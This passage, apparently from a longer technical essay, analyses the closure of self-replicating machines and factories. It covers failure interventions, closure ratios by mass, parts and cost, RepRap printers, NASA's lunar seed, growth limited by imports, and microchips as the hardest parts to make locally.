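Most of the work of control consists of dealing with things that go wrong. Suppose that building a copy takes n operations, that each fails with probability f, and that the system recovers from a share r of its failures without help. The number of times it needs outside help is then:

interventions = n × f × (1 − r)

The lunar seed has about a million parts. If each part needs ten operations, such as picking up, placing, fastening and inspecting, making a copy takes 10 million operations. The table assumes that the factory recovers from 99% of its failures. Both the ten operations per part and the 99% recovery rate are illustrative.

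| Success rate per operation | Failures per copy | Interventions per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 1,000 | 10 |

At a success rate of 99.9%, a factory that takes a working year to replicate needs help about twice a week. Cutting failures by 90% would reduce this to ten times a year, and so would raising the recovery rate from 99% to 99.9%. Improving recovery may well be easier. Ordinary factories often recover from a failure by throwing the bad part away and starting again.

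Control closure requires that the factory can survive every failure left unresolved, but it allows some interventions. For example, a factory can route parts around a broken conveyor, but it needs at least one working repair robot. The NASA design partly provides for this, since its mining robots can tow and their duties include rescuing stranded machines.

### Unattended factories and robots that build robots

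Automation has removed most people from some factories, but it has been much slower to remove the last few. Freitas and Zachary describe the Ingersoll-Rand system of the 1970s, in which three operators and a supervisor ran six machine tools on each shift. The same output would have taken about 30 conventional machines and 30 operators. A Japanese government study of 1973–1976 forecast a factory with 10 workers instead of about 750, and listed self-reproduction among its goals. Fanuc expected its robot plant to need 200 people after five years, less than a tenth of the usual number.

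By 2003, the business press was reporting that Fanuc's robots built about 50 other robots a day and that the plant could run for up to 30 days with nobody present. This is probably the nearest thing to control closure in robot manufacture, but it falls short because someone has to come in after 30 days and other factories supply the parts and materials. A month without staff mainly shows that the process is very stable and that its designers have eliminated nearly all surprises.

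Makers of humanoid robots hope to automate less predictable work. In March 2025 the American company Figure announced a plant that was to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, with its own robots helping on the line. That November it reported on eleven months of work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where its robots placed sheet-metal parts in a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres. By the company's count, they loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of operation, or about one every 50 seconds. The targets were more than 99% correct placements per shift and no human interventions. Robots that just met the accuracy target would still have misplaced about 900 parts, and a person or another machine would have had to deal with each one.

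In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that a robot using its software had made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and that the same software could assemble cardboard boxes in a factory. For part of the training, people took over by remote control when the robot made a mistake, showing it how to recover. If the robot later recovers without their help, it has gained some control closure, but it would need them again to learn a new task.

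The companies reported these figures themselves, for tasks they chose. Outside tests over a wider range of tasks have given much lower scores. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which Stanford researchers organised, entrants' software had to control a simulated robot through 50 household tasks. The winning entry scored 26%, with credit for partly completed tasks.

The 99% and the 26% are not in conflict. Figure's robots repeated one short task in a place arranged for it, whereas the simulated robot faced long sequences of steps in many different rooms. A self-replicating factory has both kinds of work. Making a million parts is repetitive, and engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit the machines. Clearing a new site, putting up the first buildings and repairing a machine that has failed in an unfamiliar way are closer to the household tasks. Neither result measures repair, which is the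 part of control closure that matters most once a factory is running. (Both date from late 2025, and robot software is improving quickly, so neither is a ceiling.)

Results on software tasks cannot fill this gap. A program that fails a test can run again a second later from exactly the same starting point, at almost no cost, whereas a robot that strips the thread of a bolt has made its next attempt harder. An AI system working on software can also inspect nearly all of the software's state, while a robot has to infer from a camera image and a few force readings whether a bearing is seated properly. Even correct code for tightening a bolt can fail if the gripper has worn loose.

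Such results have some bearing on information closure, because an AI system that can write programs, find errors in designs and work out the chemistry of an alloy could supply much of the knowledge that a factory's records leave out. To identify something like the impurity in Fogbank, it would still need robots or people to run the process, measure the output and try again.

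## What a closure percentage measures

Engineers often describe how closed a system is with a single percentage, the closure ratio, which is the share of its own requirements that the system makes itself. This percentage means little without a unit. A machine that makes 97% of its parts by mass may make only about half of them by type and less than half by value.

The NASA study used a related measure, the Tukey ratio, which is the share of all replication inputs, by mass, that comes from outside. *Feasibility* calculates it by dividing the mass of external supplies by the total mass of inputs that replication needs over the same period. A fully closed system has a Tukey ratio of zero. The team describes this as the inverse of the original version, which began as an informal measure of materials closure. If "inverse" means the reciprocal, a system that imports 4% of its inputs scores 0.04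 in the NASA version and 25 in the original, where a fully closed system would score infinity. Readers who find a Tukey ratio in an older paper therefore need to check which version it is.

The Tukey ratio is the imported share of a factory's inputs by mass. Those inputs weigh more than the machine the factory builds from them, so the ratio isn't simply 100% minus the closure ratio by mass. Suppose the lunar seed processes 4,000 tons of soil to make a 100-ton copy, 4 tons of which are imported parts. The copy's closure ratio by mass is 96%. But if all the soil counts as an input, the Tukey ratio is only about 0.1%, and digging twice as much soil for the same copy would halve it, making a more wasteful factory look more independent. Imported chemicals that the factory uses up raise the Tukey ratio without appearing in the copy.

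### One machine, several ratios

The table below is an invented bill of materials for a one-ton machine that makes most of its own parts. The machine makes the first four groups of items and imports the last three.

| Item | Mass (kg) | Pieces | Kinds | Machine hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame castings and panels | 700 | 40 | 20 | 150 | $7,000 |
| Shafts, gears and bushings | 170 | 120 | 40 | 300 | $8,000 |
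| Nuts, bolts and washers | 20 | 1,600 | 20 | 30 | $500 |
| Motors and wiring | 80 | 200 | 30 | 120 | $4,500 |
| Ball bearings (imported) | 14 | 30 | 5 | 10 | $1,000 |
| Sensors (imported) | 4 | 10 | 5 | 90 | $9,000 |
| Electronic components (imported) | 12 | 500 | 80 | 300 | $20,000 |
| **Closure ratio** | **97%** | **78%** | **55%** | **60%** | **40%** |

All five percentages are correct, but they are useful to different people. The percentage by mass matters most to whoever pays for the rocket, and the percentage by cost to whoever buys the parts. The percentage by number of kinds of part is probably the best guide for an engineer trying to close the remaining gaps, because a new kind of part may need a new process, whereas making another thousand of the same bolt only takes more time.

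The count of pieces is especially easy to change without changing the machine. Suppose the 500 electronic components sit on five circuit boards. If each board counts as one piece, closure by number of pieces rises from 78% to 98%. If the components count separately but the nuts, bolts and washers don't count, closure falls from 78% to 40%.

The other units have similar problems. Bolting a one-ton home-made counterweight to the machine would raise closure by mass from 97% to 98.5%. If the price of electronic components halved, closure by cost would rise from 40% to 50%, although the machine would still need the same number of them.

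### RepRap

RepRap is an open-source 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath designed to print its own parts. It melts plastic filament and lays it down in thin layers. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) explain in *RepRap* that Bowyer took the idea from flowers and insects. A flower needs an insect to reproduce and gives it nectar in return. RepRap would need people to assemble its copies, and would print useful objects for them in return. This division of labour made sense because machines are accurate and tireless but clumsy at handling things, while people are dexterous but less accurate and get tired.

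Full closure was never RepRap's immediate goal. Jones and colleagues point out that almost every living species depends on others, and see no reason why a replicator on Earth shouldn't do the same. They still considered closure when choosing a manufacturing process, and rejected methods that use lasers or inkjet heads partly because a printer was unlikely to be able to make either. They also decided that any part RepRap couldn't make had to be cheap and available worldwide.

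The first production model, Darwin, was an open frame of threaded steel rods joined by plastic parts. In 2008 Vik Olliver, a project member in New Zealand, assembled a working copy using a complete set of plastic parts printed by a Darwin. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009), the thesis on the mechanical design, reports that printing took about 100 hours and assembly about 20, at a total cost of about £300. On 29 May 2008 the copy itself printed a belt tensioner. This was a step towards passing the NASA team's Fertility Test, which requires the copy to build a complete third machine.

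Sells found that the Darwin printer made 48% of its own parts, excluding fasteners. Nuts, bolts and washers made up 73% of all the parts, and including them lowers the figure to 13%. He left them out partly because each joint needs at least two fasteners of four pieces each, so they dominate the count. He also argued that most of them were there to let researchers take the printer apart, so a finished product could use glue instead. The first reason is fair, but the second is less convincing as an argument about closure because Darwin couldn't make glue either. Replacing hundreds of imported bolts with one imported tube of glue greatly raises the percentage without enabling the printer to make anything new.

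The count also treated each motor and circuit board as a single part, however many components it contained. It covered the printer with one extruder (the head that melts the plastic), but not the home computer that controlled it. It could not include the people who assembled the new printer and cleaned out some of its printed holes with a drill. They also had to adjust it until it was as accurate as its parent, using callipers that RepRap couldn't make.

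Sells preferred to count parts rather than measure their mass or volume because parts correspond to the distinct elements of the design. But Jones and colleagues give the printer's weight (14 kilograms) and the volume of its printed parts (1,200 millilitres), which is enough for a rough estimate by mass. That volume of plastic weighs about 1.2 to 1.5 kilograms, depending on how much air the parts contain.

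| Measure | Share that Darwin supplied |
|---|---|
| Hours of printing and assembly | 83% |
| Parts, excluding fasteners | 48% |
| All parts | 13% |
| Mass | 8–11% |

The hours exclude the work that went into the bought parts. Darwin's closure is lowest when measured by mass, because it made the light plastic parts and bought the heavy steel ones. In the invented example, mass gave the highest figure. The next model, Mendel, also made 48% of its parts excluding fasteners, but it weighed only 7 kilograms and had nearly as much printed plastic as Darwin. Its closure by mass was therefore between about 16% and 20%, roughly twice Darwin's. Some users replaced Mendel's rolling bearings with plain ones, which raised its closure by parts count to 57%.

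RepRap scores worst on the Tukey ratio. Its plastic filament comes from a factory, so unless filament counts as part of the natural environment, all of RepRap's material inputs come from outside and its Tukey ratio is 100%. Jones and colleagues hoped to change this with polylactic acid, a plastic that people can make from starch. They thought owners with a small crop could produce their own, although one step requires drying lactic acid to less than one part water in ten million.

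Sells expected the share of printed parts to reach 67% after about a year of focused work, and 94% after roughly two more years, once the printer had heads for resin, flexible plastic and metal alloy. The remaining 6% would include motors, electronic components, cable and the wire that heats the plastic. He listed the possible solution for the heating wire as "Unknown". A printer that made 94% of its parts would therefore still have needed imported parts to move, compute or melt plastic. Sells accepted that making every part might be impossible.

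### Snappy

Garth Minette's Snappy is a RepRap printer that snaps together with almost no screws. Guinness World Records' *Most 3D-printed 3D printer* credits version 1.1c, from September 2015, with 86 printed pieces out of 110, or 78%. For the slightly later version 1.1j, RepRap's *Snappy* gives 72% or 79%, depending on whether the count includes the cable chains, which are linked plastic pieces that guide the wiring. Minette finished designing the third version in January 2018, and RepRap's *Snappy 3* gives 79% without cable chains and 85% with them. RepRap's home page now presents two other printers, Mulbot and ReprapMJ, as the state of the art, but gives no parts count for them.

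Part of Snappy's improvement may come from how the parts were counted. The page for version 3 lists about 63 printed parts, and the bought parts include six screws and six nuts. The published 79% matches the list if the count leaves out these twelve fasteners and the wiring. Including the fasteners would lower the figure to about 68%, below the 72% for version 1.1j.

Closure by cost also fell, from 29% for version 1.1j ($85 of printing material in a $292 build) to 19% for version 3 ($40 of $216), most likely because filament became cheaper. If so, the lower ratio reflects a saving for builders on the parts the printer makes itself.

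The list of bought parts changed less than any of these percentages. In the decade after Darwin, the share of printed parts rose from 48% to around 79%, mostly because designers replaced rods, belts and screws with plastic. But Snappy 3 still needs a power supply, a controller, five motors, wiring, switches, fans, a bearing, a gear, a glass plate and a "hot end", the assembly that melts the plastic. These include the motors, electronics, cable and heaters that Sells had expected to be the last imports.

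### Why few people print printers

A common criticism of RepRap is that few owners use their printer to make another, because mass production is cheaper. Hackaday's *The Most Self-Replicating RepRap Yet* (2015) dates the shift away from self-replication to about 2011, when money came into the field and profit margins became the goal for all but a small group of enthusiasts.

Jones and colleagues estimated that the number of machines grew from four RepRaps in early 2008 to about 4,500 by 2010. They could not tell how many of these were replicated RepRaps and how many were "RepStraps", printers that can make parts for a RepRap but not a significant fraction of their own. Some replication certainly occurred, because at least one owner printed a complete set of parts and sold it to others.

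Sells argued that replication could eventually beat mass production. He compared a moulding machine that makes 10,000 combs an hour with a machine that makes one comb a day but also copies itself. If the population doubles daily, its daily output overtakes the moulding machine's after 18 days. This comparison is weak because it ignores the time and parts needed for each copy. Each copy of Darwin took about 20 hours of somebody's time and a set of bought parts. The comparison also ignores that the owner of a moulding machine can use the profits to buy a second one.

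Mass production had an advantage over printing even for RepRap's own parts. Sells reports that a project member redesigned Darwin's printed parts to be laser-cut from acrylic, which was cheaper. Companies soon sold laser-cut printers as kits. By 2018, factories were selling complete printers for around $200, about what the parts and plastic for Snappy 3 cost, so an owner who wanted a second printer could save nothing by printing one.

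This criticism is about incentives, and a machine can be capable of copying itself even if nobody has a reason to use it that way. If the printer factories closed, owners would have a reason to print printers again, but they would still need motors and circuit boards, which also come from factories.

### The 90–96% estimates

The closure figures repeated most often in the space manufacturing literature are 90% and 96%. *Feasibility* takes them from three studies, by Bock (1979), Miller and Smith (1979), and O'Neill and colleagues (1980). It says that they apply to "specific nonreplicating production applications", meaning factories that make a particular product in space and import the remaining 4–10% from Earth.

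Such a figure describes only the product, not how much of itself the factory could make. Suppose a lunar plant makes solar panels and gets 96% of their mass from lunar soil. The plant itself consists of furnaces, saws, vacuum chambers and robots. If it can't make any of these, its closure with respect to itself is zero, and all of a second plant has to come from Earth. The two percentages would be close only if the plant consisted mostly of solar panels.

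*Feasibility* keeps the word "nonreplicating", but the figures are easy to misread because they appear as an example immediately after a statement that partial closure makes a system partially self-replicating. A little later, the team advises settling for 90–95% closure in replicating systems. This advice comes from the extraction-ratio calculations, which are separate from the three earlier studies. A reader could easily take the two similar ranges as independent support for the same conclusion.

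In 2004 Freitas and Merkle repeated the passage almost word for word, including the word "nonreplicating". Their vitamin C example comes directly after it, so the estimates for products again appear next to a discussion of self-replication.

Freitas and Merkle also quote George Friedman, who wrote that if a lunar operation can really make solar cells with 96% closure, it needs a factor of 25 less material from Earth. That factor is 100 divided by 4, but it leaves out the mass of the factory. If the factory weighs 100 tons and makes 1,000 tons of solar cells, the total shipped from Earth is 140 tons, and the saving is a factor of about 7. At 10,000 tons of cells, it is a factor of 20. The saving approaches 25 only when the factory's output is very large compared with its own mass.

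Friedman knew of this problem. He thought the ratio of production equipment mass to product mass deserved more emphasis, and gave chip-making as the worst case. His use of the 96% figure is reasonable because he applies it to a product and makes it conditional. It would be a mistake to claim that a lunar factory could make 96% of itself, because none of these figures measures that.

### A high average and a missing part

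Even a correct figure of 96% for a whole factory would not show that it could replicate. A closure ratio is an average over everything the system needs, while replication depends on the item in shortest supply. If each copy needs n<sub>i</sub> of item i, and the system can obtain a<sub>i</sub> of it by any means, the number of copies it can build is limited by:

copies ≤ the smallest value of a<sub>i</sub> / n<sub>i</sub>

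If the invented machine can no longer get electronic components, a<sub>i</sub> is zero for those items and the machine can't make any copies. But its closure ratios are still 97%, 78%, 55%, 60% and 40%.

Vitamin C is an extreme biological case. An adult needs less than 100 milligrams a day, about 0.003% of the roughly three kilograms of food and drink they consume. A diet without it would be more than 99.99% complete by mass, but a person who ate only that diet would develop scurvy within months and eventually die.

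The number of parts makes the problem worse. With roughly 1,000 kinds of part, a lunar seed that could make 96% of them would lack 40. Suppose instead that its designers are 99.9% confident, for each kind, that the factory can make it. If the chances are independent, the probability that it can make all 1,000 is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. (Real failures would be correlated, since one missing process may affect many parts, so this is only an illustration.)

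Some imports are dispensable, however. Sells recorded why the design included each part that Darwin couldn't print. The springs, cable ties, metal foil and fibreboard bed were there only for convenience. A solenoid operated a valve in the extruder, but the printer worked without the valve. The motors and the heating element had no substitute. A parts count counts all these imports equally, so removing the cable ties improves the ratio even though they were never an obstacle to replication.

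The useful test is to remove each import in turn and ask whether the system could still finish a working copy, perhaps more slowly or with a cruder part. Imports include anything that comes from outside, such as an assembler's labour, a pair of callipers or a computer. The system is autonomous only if it passes this test for every import. Passing isn't sufficient, because two imports may be substitutes for each other. A factory might manage without imported bolts by using imported glue, and without the glue by using the bolts, but not without both. The final check is therefore to remove all the imports at once.

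A system with a lower closure ratio can be more autonomous than one with a higher ratio. One factory might make 70% of its own mass and buy the rest as steel beams, which it has the equipment and materials to make but can get cheaply from a neighbour. Another might make 99.9% and import a single kind of chip that it can't make or replace. If deliveries stop, the first factory takes longer to build each copy, but the second can't build any.

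Closure ratios are still useful for estimating the cost of imports. If delivery to the Moon costs $100,000 per kilogram, sending the whole 1,000-kilogram invented machine costs $100 million, while sending only the 30 kilograms it can't make costs $3 million. A designer who wants to save money has good reason to reach 97% but little reason to go further, since making the rest on the Moon would save at most another $3 million per copy and might require a chip factory. For a designer who expects deliveries to stop, those 30 kilograms matter more than the other 970 because the machine can't make them itself.

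## How imports limit growth and survival

A factory that makes 96% of its own mass has to import the other 4%. For a 100-ton factory, that is only 4 tons. But if the factory keeps doubling, that 4% soon comes to thousands of tons. Even after growth stops, the factory still needs deliveries to replace imported parts that wear out.

### The import equation

A system needs new machinery for growth and for replacement. Let G be the tons of machinery it adds each year to grow. Let M be its installed mass and w the fraction of that mass that wears out each year, so replacement takes w × M tons. If c is the closure ratio by mass, the system makes the share c of all this machinery and imports the rest:

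imports per year = (1 − c) × (G + w × M)

If each doubling takes the same time, G is proportional to M, so the expression in brackets doubles whenever M does. A system with fixed imports can therefore keep doubling at this pace only if its imported share, 1 − c, halves each time.

The table is for a 100-ton seed and excludes replacement. The last column gives the closure ratio at which each doubling would need only 4 tons of imports, as the first does.

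| Doubling | Mass afterwards (tons) | Imports at 96% closure (tons) | Closure needed to import only 4 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 96% |
| 2 | 400 | 8 | 98% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 64 | 99.75% |
| 8 | 25,600 | 512 | 99.97% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 2,048 | 99.992% |

At 96% closure, the ten doublings need about 4,090 tons of imports in total, half of it for the last doubling.

If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, the 102,400-ton factory needs about 410 tons of imports a year to stay the same size. A stock of 4,090 tons, equal to the imported parts already installed, would last about ten years without growth. Such a stock lasts 1/w years at any degree of closure, where w is the fraction of machinery that wears out each year. At 99% closure, the stock would be about 1,020 tons and would also last ten years.

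Growth uses up the stock much faster. If the factory kept doubling every two years, 4,090 tons would last about 20 months. But if it had skipped its tenth doubling and stored the imports instead, it would have half the machinery and a ten-year supply of parts.

A fixed supply of imports also limits a system's size. Growth stops when replacing worn machinery uses all the imports, which happens when M equals the yearly imports divided by (1 − c) × w. At 96% closure and 10% wear, 40 tons of imports a year can support at most 10,000 tons of machinery, however fast the machines can copy themselves.

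### NASA's growth table

*Feasibility* includes a table of how fast the 100-ton lunar seed could multiply. The table assumes that setting up the seed takes the first working year, and that every unit then copies itself once per working year. The calendar times are twice as long. In a second, "fast-exponential" version, all the existing units cooperate on each new one, so that it starts work sooner.

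| Working years | Calendar years | Output with simple doubling (tons a year) | Output with fast growth (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1,236,700 |
| 11 | 22 | 102,400 | 3,361,700 |

The NASA team wrote that output could reach about a million tons a year "in just 10 years". Those are 10 working years, taken from the fast column, and they span 20 calendar years. With simple doubling, output after ten calendar years is 1,600 tons a year.

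The printed formula for output is also wrong. It is P = 100 log<sub>2</sub> N for N units, which gives 1,000 tons a year for 1,024 units. The table lists 102,400 tons, which matches P = 100N, the correct formula if each unit makes 100 tons a year.

The fast column seems to be one year too optimistic. Its formula, T = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, allows only half a year for building the second unit, but only one unit exists at that point, and it takes a year to copy itself. Correcting this moves every entry after the first down a row, so output after ten working years would be about 455,000 tons a year.

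The table leaves out imports and wear, which is a larger problem for anyone applying it to a partly closed system. Its row for 11 working years has 1,024 units, the same number as the ten doublings above. At 96% closure, those units would need the same 4,090 tons from Earth, plus about 1,180 tons to replace worn parts during the growth if wear is 10% per calendar year.

### After the imports stop

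A system that loses its imports may only run its existing equipment, or it may also maintain it by replacing worn parts, replicate, or grow. Growing here means adding machinery faster than the old machinery wears out. The table shows what each of these four states takes from storage for the 102,400-ton factory.

| State | Imported parts needed from storage |
|---|---|
| Running | None, until an essential part fails |
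| Maintaining | 410 tons a year |
| Replicating | 4 tons per 100-ton copy, plus upkeep |
| Growing, with a two-year doubling time | About 2,600 tons a year on average over the next doubling |

Ellery argues in his work on alien probes that a population of self-replicating machines keeps growing as long as its replication rate exceeds its failure rate. If factories last ten years on average and each builds a copy every two years, the population grows. If a shortage of parts slows this to one copy every fifteen years, the population shrinks, even though every copy works and can replicate.

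A copy also needs its own supply of imported parts to reproduce. If the parent uses its last 4 tons of imports to build a new factory, the new factory will run but can't build another. It would fail the NASA team's Fertility Test, although it is identical to its parent.

The ten-year estimate for maintenance assumes that the stock contains the right mix of parts. Suppose 0.1% of the factory's mass consists of imported seals that last one year, while its other imported parts last about 13 years. Total upkeep is still about 410 tons a year, of which 102 tons are seals. But if the stock has parts in the same proportions as the factory, it contains only 102 tons of seals, which run out after one year with nearly 3,700 tons of other parts still in storage.

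Without a stock, the same seals would stop the factory within about a year, although most of its machinery would work for another decade. A vitamin that wears out quickly can therefore limit how long the factory can run and maintain itself. Stocking parts according to how fast the factory uses them would prevent this. About 1,020 tons of seals and 3,070 tons of other parts would last the full ten years, provided that the seals don't deteriorate in storage.

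The factory could also survive longer by shrinking. If it shut down half its machines, upkeep would fall to 205 tons a year, and the idle half would contain another 2,050 tons of imported parts. Together with the original stock, these parts would last about 30 years if the salvaged ones were as good as new and the mix matched what the remaining machines needed.

### A probe that carries its own imports

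Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a self-replicating spacecraft weighing about 70 kilograms. It would scoop up asteroid material, turn it into a metal clay and print mechanical parts from the clay for a robot arm to assemble. Chips, sensors and solar cells would come from Earth. The first probe would carry extra sets of these and pass them on to its copies, so replication would end when the sets ran out. Dividing the work among more probes would use up the sets sooner but wouldn't increase the number of copies.

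According to Borgue and Hein, the probe could make 47 kilograms of its own mass, about 70%, and would need 23 kilograms of imports per copy. But 45 of those 47 kilograms are mining and manufacturing equipment that a conventional probe doesn't need, so a conventional probe would weigh 25 kilograms. Each copy therefore saves 2 kilograms of launch mass compared with sending another conventional probe, and it would take about 23 copies to make up for the 45 kilograms of extra equipment on the first one. Borgue and Hein are more optimistic and expect a benefit for missions with more than roughly a dozen probes.

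Even the 2 kilograms are doubtful. The 47 kilograms seem to include the full mass of the mining and manufacturing modules, but Borgue and Hein list those modules' wiring, circuits and electrical components among the things to bring from Earth. If these parts weigh more than 2 kilograms, a copy would need more mass from Earth than a conventional probe, and replication would save no launch mass.

### A lunar industry that starts below replication

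The import equation suggests another strategy, which is to stay small until closure is high and grow afterwards. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013), in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, modelled a lunar industry of this kind. (The free online version of the paper dates from 2016.)

Metzger and colleagues wanted to land as little mass as possible. A complete self-replicating factory would be too heavy to send affordably. Leaving out chip-making would make the first shipment lighter, but the industry would then need more and more imported electronics as it grew. They therefore proposed starting with a set of machines too limited to replicate itself and improving each generation until the industry could make everything.

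The first set weighs about 7.7 tons. It has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms, or 5% of the total mass, not counting those in the power station, which the model does not list separately. If everything else were made locally, closure by mass would be close to 95%.

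The first generation of machines would be modern, but the machines they built would be cruder and heavier because the first lunar alloys would be poor. Metzger and colleagues compare this second generation to equipment from the 1700s and account for its extra mass with a "crudeness factor" that multiplies the mass of each machine. Later generations would bring the technology up to date.

| Generation | Crudeness factor | Source of electronics | Share of electronics made on the Moon | Control |
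|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Complete machines come from Earth | None | Teleoperation, possibly with people on site |
| 2.0 | 2.5 | Electronics boxes come from Earth | Not given | Teleoperation |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | Crude components local, boxes from Earth | Not given | Teleoperation |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | Circuit boards local, chips from Earth | 90% | Teleoperation, first trials of autonomy |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | Industry builds chip-making machines | 95% | Closely supervised autonomy |
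| 5.0 | 1.0 | Chips local | 99% | Loosely supervised autonomy |
| 6.0 | 1.0 | Everything local | 100% | Nearly full autonomy |

If electronics remain about 5% of the mass, the imported share falls to 0.5% in generation 3.0, 0.25% in generation 4.0 and 0.05% in generation 5.0. That last figure is about a hundredth of the starting share, which would allow six or seven doublings without an increase in imports.

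Metzger and colleagues ran two main cases, both with two-year generations. When the machines work at full speed, the industry needs 41 tons from Earth and ends with 40,000 tons of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. When they work at half speed, the slowest rate that met the model's targets for survival and growth, the industry stays near 100 tons until it reaches full closure. It needs 12 tons from Earth over about 20 years and ends about eight years behind the faster case, with 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots.

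The slower case saves 29 tons of launch mass by postponing growth until it no longer requires imports. Metzger and colleagues also calculated the launch mass for an industry that kept growing but never made its own chips. It rose exponentially, as the import equation predicts for a fixed closure ratio. They concluded that within a few decades, the chips alone would become too expensive to launch.

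In this design, each generation of the industry can build something more advanced than itself, so the industry may never replicate in the strict sense. Metzger and colleagues also avoid the term "self-replicator", which they take to mean a complete set of machines in one place. They expect specialised sites to supply each other, so that one laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon. The industry as a whole could then be fully closed even if no single site was.

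### How much the model can support

The 12-ton figure depends on several favourable assumptions, including that each 3D printer makes 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour. Commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds, a generation might take as long as ten years to build the next. Adding printers helps only up to a point because the next generation needs those printers too. Metzger and colleagues put the minimum time at about three months for a 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour for 70% of the time, but those figures give nearly six months. They suggest using the printers to make moulds and casting most parts, which could well be faster.

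Sunlight and robot speed also strongly affect growth and launch mass. The main cases assume a site near a pole where the industry has power 70% of the time. Reducing that to 40% cuts the industry's growth by more than a factor of ten. If the robots take three times as long to assemble each machine, the launch mass rises from 41 to about 83 tons, since the early robots come from Earth. Allowing another six to eight years could avoid the extra launch mass.

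The model also assumes much less energy and digging than the NASA design. The first set uses 64 kilowatts of electricity to make 4 kilograms of parts an hour, or 58 MJ per kilogram. This is about a ninth of the lunar seed's nominal energy budget per kilogram, and less than it takes to produce aluminium from ore on Earth. Mirrors would supply additional heat, and the model includes far more solar cells than it needs, which leaves some margin for error.

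The set processes about 20 kilograms of soil an hour, which gives an extraction ratio of 5. This is below the minimum of 10 that the NASA team set for recovering enough hydrogen, carbon, boron and chlorine. Metzger and colleagues can get hydrogen and carbon from ice near the lunar poles, but they don't explain where boron and chlorine would come from.

The model's assumptions about wear are more cautious in one respect, because nearly every machine retires after one generation, which amounts to replacing half the industry each year. But solar cells and robots stay in service, and the model does not simulate individual breakdowns. The first generation has only one refinery, so a failure there could stop that generation entirely.

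Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, wrote that the idealised model "may prove far too simplistic" if hardware fails with nobody there to repair it. Robots at the time couldn't troubleshoot other robots well enough, so work at a site might stop until a replacement arrived from Earth. If nobody had found the cause, the replacement might fail in the same way. He therefore preferred building the industry next to a crewed outpost. A study he cites put the cost of an outpost for two to four people at $88 billion.

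Metzger also gave a much higher cost for the industry itself. The 2013 paper had estimated about half a billion dollars to launch enough mass to land 12 tons on the Moon, but this covered only the trip to low Earth orbit and left out development and the wages of remote operators. Metzger scaled from the cost of the International Space Station to get $17 billion to $60 billion for 12 to 42 tons of hardware. He considered this an overestimate because factory equipment doesn't have to meet the safety standards of a crewed station.

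The 2016 paper says that 42 tons from Earth could produce up to 100,000 tons of equipment, a reduction in launch mass of "better than 20,000:1", but those figures give only about 2,400 to 1. The earlier paper had 41 tons producing 40,000 tons, a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. The 100,000 may be a slip, because that was the number of robots in the earlier paper. The 2016 paper also says that the 1980 NASA factory had only 80% closure, whereas *Feasibility* describes a seed able to make all of its own components. At 80% closure, ten doublings would need about 20,500 tons of imports.

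Centauri Dreams (2017), a website about interstellar exploration, puts full closure at generation 4, eight years after the start. In the original model, generation 4.0 still imports its chips, and full closure comes only with generation 6.0. This difference matters because an industry that lost contact with Earth at generation 4 would have only its stored chips to maintain itself or finish its chip-making machines.

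For some products, it may not make sense to build the machinery locally. *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) analyses an industry whose equipment comes from one planet and works by remote control on another. Its closure ratio for machinery is zero, so it must import all the equipment it needs to grow and to replace worn-out machines. The industry could still be profitable if each machine makes many times its own mass in propellant before it wears out.

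### Exponential growth and discounting

Investors value future income less than present income, which counts against projects that take decades to pay off. *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (Ellery, 2017) argues that replication overcomes this problem. At a discount rate of 10%, income a year from now is worth about 9% less than income today. An ordinary factory has fixed capacity, so the present value of its yearly income steadily falls. A self-replicating factory's output could grow much faster than the discount rate reduces its value.

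Ellery estimated that a prototype would take six years and $12 million to $15 million, and that a version that could fly to the Moon would take another two to three years. If each factory then built two copies every six months, he expected two million factories after six years. This seems too high even on his own assumptions. His formula adds the populations of all the generations, so it counts surviving factories repeatedly, and it uses 13 generations when only 12 fit into six years. The number of factories would triple every six months, reaching about 530,000 after six years.

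More importantly, the formula has no terms for imports, wear or failure. If each factory needed one kilogram of parts from Earth, 530,000 of them would need 530 tons. If deliveries were fixed, growth would slow, then stop once replacements used all the imported parts. Income would then level off, and the present value of each year's income would again fall by about 9% a year.

Ellery's argument therefore works only if the factories reach full closure, or if their need for imports falls as fast as their numbers rise. His group had made progress on motors but had not yet printed electronics. He reported that the group had been unable to attract investment, which he attributed to the technology being too far from the market.

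## Microchips as the hardest part to make locally

Nearly every replicating system described so far imports its microchips, at least at first. A factory with furnaces, moulds and a lathe can make thousands of kinds of parts, but making chips requires a separate set of machines that themselves contain chips.

### Tons of equipment for ounces of chips

Friedman's ratio of equipment mass to product mass can be used to choose which parts to import as vitamins, since a higher ratio makes a stronger case for importing. The lunar seed's casting robot has a low ratio of 0.015, based on an illustrative mass of 1.5 tons and moulds for 100 tons of parts a year. Microchips are Friedman's worst case. He wrote of many tons of equipment producing a few ounces, which puts microchips at "the top of everyone's list" of vitamins.

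Freitas and Merkle put the mass ratio of machine to chips at about 35,000 for a chip-making machine that weighs several tons and contains a few ounces of chips. That figure is the number of ounces in a metric ton, so it is accurate only to an order of magnitude. They add that a machine making one chip a minute needs about 24 days to make its own mass in chips.

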